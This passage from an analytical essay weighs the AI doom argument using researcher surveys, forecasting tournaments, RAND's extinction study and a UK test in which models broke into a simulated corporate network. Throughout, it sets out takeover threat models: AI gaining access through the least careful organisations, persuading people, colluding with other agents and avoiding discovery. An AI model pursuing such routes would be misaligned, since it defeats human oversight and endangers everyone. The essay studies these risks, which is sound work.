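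That last result suggests the survey is less biased but also less informative. If people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same median answer as everyone else, the answer probably doesn't reflect much expertise.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions. One asked about future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, another added a limit of 100 years, and the third asked about "human inability to control" advanced AI causing it. The median answer was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so the probability of disaster from loss of control can't be higher than the total. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad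 as extinction, depending on how they were asked. The "over half" in 2024 may therefore reflect more worry or just the wording.

Some readers also missed that the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the headlines of January 2024 were about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts acknowledges that many respondents may have had something other than literal extinction in mind.

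In another study, people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave extinction estimates almost a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that researchers who write 5% mean something so tiny, since anyone who did would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. That is a sensible answer, but a probability that can change so much with the answer format is a poor basis for policy.

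The surveys refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. But neither side can rely much on the researchers' authority, because their median forecast for a famous mathematics problem was 28 years too late. That error weakens both a defender's appeal to their views on extinction and a critic's appeal to their caution about timelines.

### Better forecasts and the remaining disagreement

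Sceptics have often underestimated AI, but the tournament's results don't support the conclusion that they should now accept the doom argument. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared individuals, those with better short-run accuracy were neither more nor less worried about extinction. The comparison is crude because the 38 questions also covered subjects such as carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so someone could have a good total score and still have been badly wrong about AI.

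In a later project with 22 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the source of the disagreement. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together, the groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other's view, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

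Evidence about capability does little to close the gap between a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20%. Suppose the sceptic becomes certain that AI will grow powerful enough to overpower humanity, and changes no other belief. If the sceptic had previously given that growth a 10% chance, the risk estimate rises tenfold, to 1.2%. To reach 20%, the sceptic would have to have given it only a 0.6% chance. Few people who have thought about the rest of this century are that sure AI will stall. Most of the gap must come from different expectations about what a powerful AI would do and how people would respond.

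The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Severe harm meant extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Part of the groups' apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing.

Timing is also the main issue for Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay on unfalsifiable doom and is one of the most prominent sceptics to have kept up with recent progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Patel, by contrast, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple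 of years.

The record of underestimates is a reason to wonder whether 2040 is too late, but it doesn't refute Erdil, because full automation would show up in employment and economic output, where cautious forecasts have been about right so far. Erdil also doesn't predict a ceiling on AI capabilities. Someone who accepted his figures would still expect AI to take over nearly all human work within the lifetime of most people now alive, and see a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years.

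More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

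## From capability to power: how much would be enough to threaten humanity?

Even if everyone agreed that artificial general intelligence had arrived, premise 3 of the doom argument, that AI will become capable enough to overpower humanity, would still be unsettled. Nobody has convincingly explained what level of capability would be enough, or why. Critics are right that ability doesn't turn into power by itself, but many of the barriers they describe work only while people keep AI away from money, machines and authority. One barrier that doesn't depend on such choices, the difficulty of breaking into a well-built computer network, looks much weaker than it did at the start of 2026.

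### Enough for what?

The dangerous level depends partly on the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate claims, each needing its own argument. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't establish any of them. For the doom argument, three cases matter most:

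| Outcome | What the AI must be able to do | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Do important jobs well enough that people hand them over | People lose any realistic way to take the jobs back |
| Takeover against resistance | Beat organised opponents at the few abilities that decide the contest | The AI gains access to the systems it needs |
| Extinction | Control dangerous physical systems and keep going without people | Nobody survives anywhere |

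AI at about human level might be enough for the first outcome, while the third requires far more capable AI. Since disempowerment counts as doom, a critic can't refute premise 3 by showing that extinction would be very hard to cause.

The level also depends on the opposition. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can calculate G. But the formula explains why there is no single dangerous level of capability. The same model could be safe in a world with good security and dangerous in one that had connected it to every bank and power station. A defender can still name a level for a given year and given defences,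 and then leave it alone.

### Gorillas, geniuses and corporations

Many defenders rely on an analogy instead. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. If machines become more intelligent than people, our survival could similarly depend on them. Bostrom used this comparison in a radio interview in 2015.

Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla analogy depicts people as helpless without showing which abilities would make them so. A proper argument would identify what the machine can do, then explain how that becomes power over people who may oppose it. Brock is right. The analogy does show that a large enough difference in ability can decide who is in charge, but not how large the difference has to be. People also have a chance to inspect an AI, limit its access to tools or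 cut off its electricity, while gorillas never had comparable control over humans.

Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, objects in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that individual intelligence isn't what made humans powerful. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might spend all day getting a pot of water, with an average American today, who can buy drinks from overseas. The American is more powerful because of knowledge and tools that other people have built up and shared. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than any person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

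Grace allows an exception for work that depends on the best individual. If no person can solve a problem, society can't either, and the first AI to solve it overtakes everyone at once. The Navier–Stokes solution is an example, so it is weaker evidence than it seems about an AI's power to win a conflict, which depends much more on supplies, allies and organisation.

Intelligence doesn't seem to bring people much power over each other, either. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. These comparisons are limited, because clever people can't copy themselves and they live under laws that protect everyone else.

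Grace's best test of the doom argument is to replace "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things far beyond any one person. Yet they haven't taken over the world, so the argument must need something more. Grace suggests that corporations may have failed to take over because they consist of people, who can restrain them, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough. A defender can reasonably reply that an AI might have none of these limitations. But the danger would then depend on particular properties, not just greater-than-human ability, and the defender has to show that AI would have them.

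Grace wrote this before ChatGPT came out. She expected distrust to hold AI back, because employers would hesitate to rely on systems whose values they couldn't check. That prediction has held up poorly, since in 2026 AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies even though nobody can fully check those systems' values. Her conclusion has held up better. She thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

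### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on a similar distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. They think people can stop very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power by limiting what the systems may access and keeping people in charge of important decisions. They are much less hopeful about making an arbitrarily powerful system behave well. Many defenders of the doom argument think instead that nobody can keep power away from a superintelligence, so the outcome depends entirely on its goals.

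Their distinction makes a good rebuttal of premise 3 because it would hold even if AI became extremely capable. But it describes something people can do, and companies have strong commercial reasons not to do it. An AI agent that can read your email, spend your money and change your software is more useful than one that has to ask each time. So the distinction lowers the probability of doom only as far as people act on it.

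Pinker argues that knowledge comes only from observation and experiment. This would further limit an AI, because it would have to test any new weapon or machine. Kraus reports Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that a superintelligence would run advanced simulations, extract more from existing data, over-engineer its designs so that they worked despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that they would make a revolutionary technology easy to develop, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

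The need for experiments is a serious obstacle to any scenario that depends on technology nobody has invented yet. It matters less if existing technology would be enough, or if the work is digital and can be tested quickly.

### Slow adoption

AI capabilities can take a long time to produce effects, as business use shows. By late 2026, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Yet only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. Gallup found that 16% of US employees use it daily. In McKinsey's August survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

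This pattern is normal for new technologies. Williams notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. A critic can fairly say that if capability turned into power quickly, AI should have had a larger effect on the economy by now.

But adoption is slow mainly because people have to choose products, retrain staff, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. An AI pursuing its own goals wouldn't need most of them to do any of this. It would also depend on the least careful organisations instead of the average one. If, to use invented numbers, a thousand organisations control something an AI needs and 99% of them refuse it access, ten are still left. The average adoption rate is also misleading because adoption is uneven, with over 60% of firms in computing and publishing using AI.

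Slow adoption gives some protection, because an AI has fewer ways to affect the world if few factories, banks or armies rely on it. The adoption figures are therefore good evidence that gradual disempowerment isn't close, but weaker evidence against the risk of an AI seizing what it needs.

### Copies, speed and persuasion

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry would certainly lose, because the modern army has two centuries of additional technology. The soldiers of 1825 were about as intelligent as today's, so the example supports Grace's account of where power comes from. To use it, a defender has to explain how the AI would get technology that far ahead of ours.

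The better answers concern quantity. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than a person, store far more in memory, and copy itself in minutes. Grace agrees that the total amount of AI labour matters. AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems that together matched a million human civilisations probably could.

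Patel says AI already works about ten times as fast as people. An agent working at that speed around the clock would complete about 44 working years in a calendar year. By this rough calculation, fewer than 7,000 copies of such an agent could do as much work in one year as a hundred thousand people did in three. OpenAI has already used more agents than that, about 10,000, on the Navier–Stokes problem.

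The calculation answers only part of Grace's objection. A population of agents can be as large as a society, and Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. But most of the people in the Manhattan Project built and operated factories, and thinking can't replace that work. If the agents were copies of one model, they would also tend to have the same ideas, as Naam's objection to agent swarms implies. And they would run on computers that somebody owns and could switch off.

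Large numbers of AIs could also help humanity. Kraus points out that by the time a superintelligence appeared, there might be billions of other highly competent AI agents, some of them working for people who want to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side, and that they might cooperate with each other and exclude us. This reply relies on premise 4, so a critic who rejects that premise has no reason to accept the reply. Kraus adds that even imperfect alignment might prevent widespread collusion.

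An AI that lacks hands or legal rights could still act through people. Grace imagines a world where AI systems have no property, votes or pay, and sees a constant risk that people will willingly give them power because they argue so well. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, since human persuaders are already close to the limit. If they are right, AI won't gain power through superhuman persuasion. But people also delegate without any special persuasion when it saves them money or trouble, as Alexander argued to Pinker. This point is harder to answer because each decision to delegate can be sensible even if the decisions are dangerous in total.

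None of these routes requires an intelligence explosion. In his November essay, Smith says that nearly all discussions of AI safety in San Francisco centre on whether such an explosion is near, and that he has come to doubt this is the right question. Steady progress would be enough to produce AI that could threaten us. Even if the number of agents that companies can run only doubles every year, it will be about a thousand times higher in ten years and a million times higher in twenty.

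Smith's view leaves open what level would be dangerous, though, and steady growth also gives people longer to respond. Grace expects that if AI labour took several decades to outgrow human labour, humanity would gain extensive experience dealing with AI systems that seek power. Premise 5 concerns whether we would use that time well.

### Could AI kill everyone?

RAND, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, has studied extinction, the hardest of the three outcomes. Michael Vermeer, who led the 2025 study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and counted an attempt as a failure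 if anyone survived.

| Pathway | Finding |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors, even if AI launched every warhead |
| Pandemic | A plausible threat, but isolated communities would be very hard to reach |
| Climate change | Ordinary warming would leave somewhere to live, but deliberate large-scale production of much stronger greenhouse gases might not |

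The pandemic case shows that extinction is a demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the population. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in 1.7 million.

Two of the three pathways nevertheless count against the team's starting hypothesis. Vermeer concludes that extinction is possible, but would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident. To succeed, an AI would need all four of the following: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to win people's help and avoid discovery for long enough, and the ability to continue without human support.

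The list is more useful to both sides than a probability, because people can watch for each item and try to prevent it. But the study doesn't specify how capable an AI must be to acquire the second, third and fourth items. It also examined only three pathways, so its finding that these are difficult doesn't rule out a fourth. Nor does the study show that any AI will ever be able to follow the two pathways it found possible.

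The Existential Risk Observatory replied that once people had permanently lost control, an AI would not need to hurry and could have billions of years to carry out its plan. This is a good criticism of treating extinction as a single campaign against a functioning civilisation, since isolated survivors would be much less of an obstacle to an AI that nobody could stop. However, the reply depends on the AI having already taken control, which is the part of premise 3 that most needs an argument.

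RAND's fourth requirement also creates a problem for critics such as Pinker, who treats AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard. This dependence is a safeguard against extinction, because an AI that needed people to run the power stations would have a reason to keep them alive. But an AI that only wanted control wouldn't need to meet the fourth requirement as long as people kept working for it.

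### Breaking into a defended network

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of an unusually demanding test of hacking, one ability relevant to a takeover. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike its earlier simulations, this one had no deliberately planted weakness for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a security firm helped to build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

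| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AI models have improved quickly at simulated cyberattacks since spring. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had expected its Zero Energy simulation to remain difficult for some time, but the two Astra models solved it the first time it was used. They also formed hypotheses and ran experiments, which the institute had not seen models do in its simulations before. This is some evidence against the view that the need to experiment will always hold AI back, at least in software.

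Several conditions made the models' job easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, as if they had already broken partway in. Having no internet access made the job harder, and the institute regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to navigate.

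Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this network but only weak evidence about others. Even if every run had identical conditions, a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. More importantly, the institute didn't test whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. The ability to break into well-defended networks and keep access to them seems relevant to premise 3, but this result covers only breaking in.

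The second half could be much harder. Suppose an AI has to get into 20 organisations, and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 88%. A proponent of the doom argument can answer that an organisation may notice an intrusion and still fail to stop it, and that its security staff will often have to work out what is happening while the AI acts faster than they can. The institute's result can't settle this, because nobody was defending the network.

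The next version of Zero Energy will test two starting positions separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, which will show how much the configuration error mattered. We would learn more about power from a version with a professional security team on duty. The two sides could agree on the standard beforehand, such as keeping access for a month against a team that expects an attack. In April a critic could reasonably have said that AI still couldn't compromise a properly hardened network, but that claim held for less than eight months.
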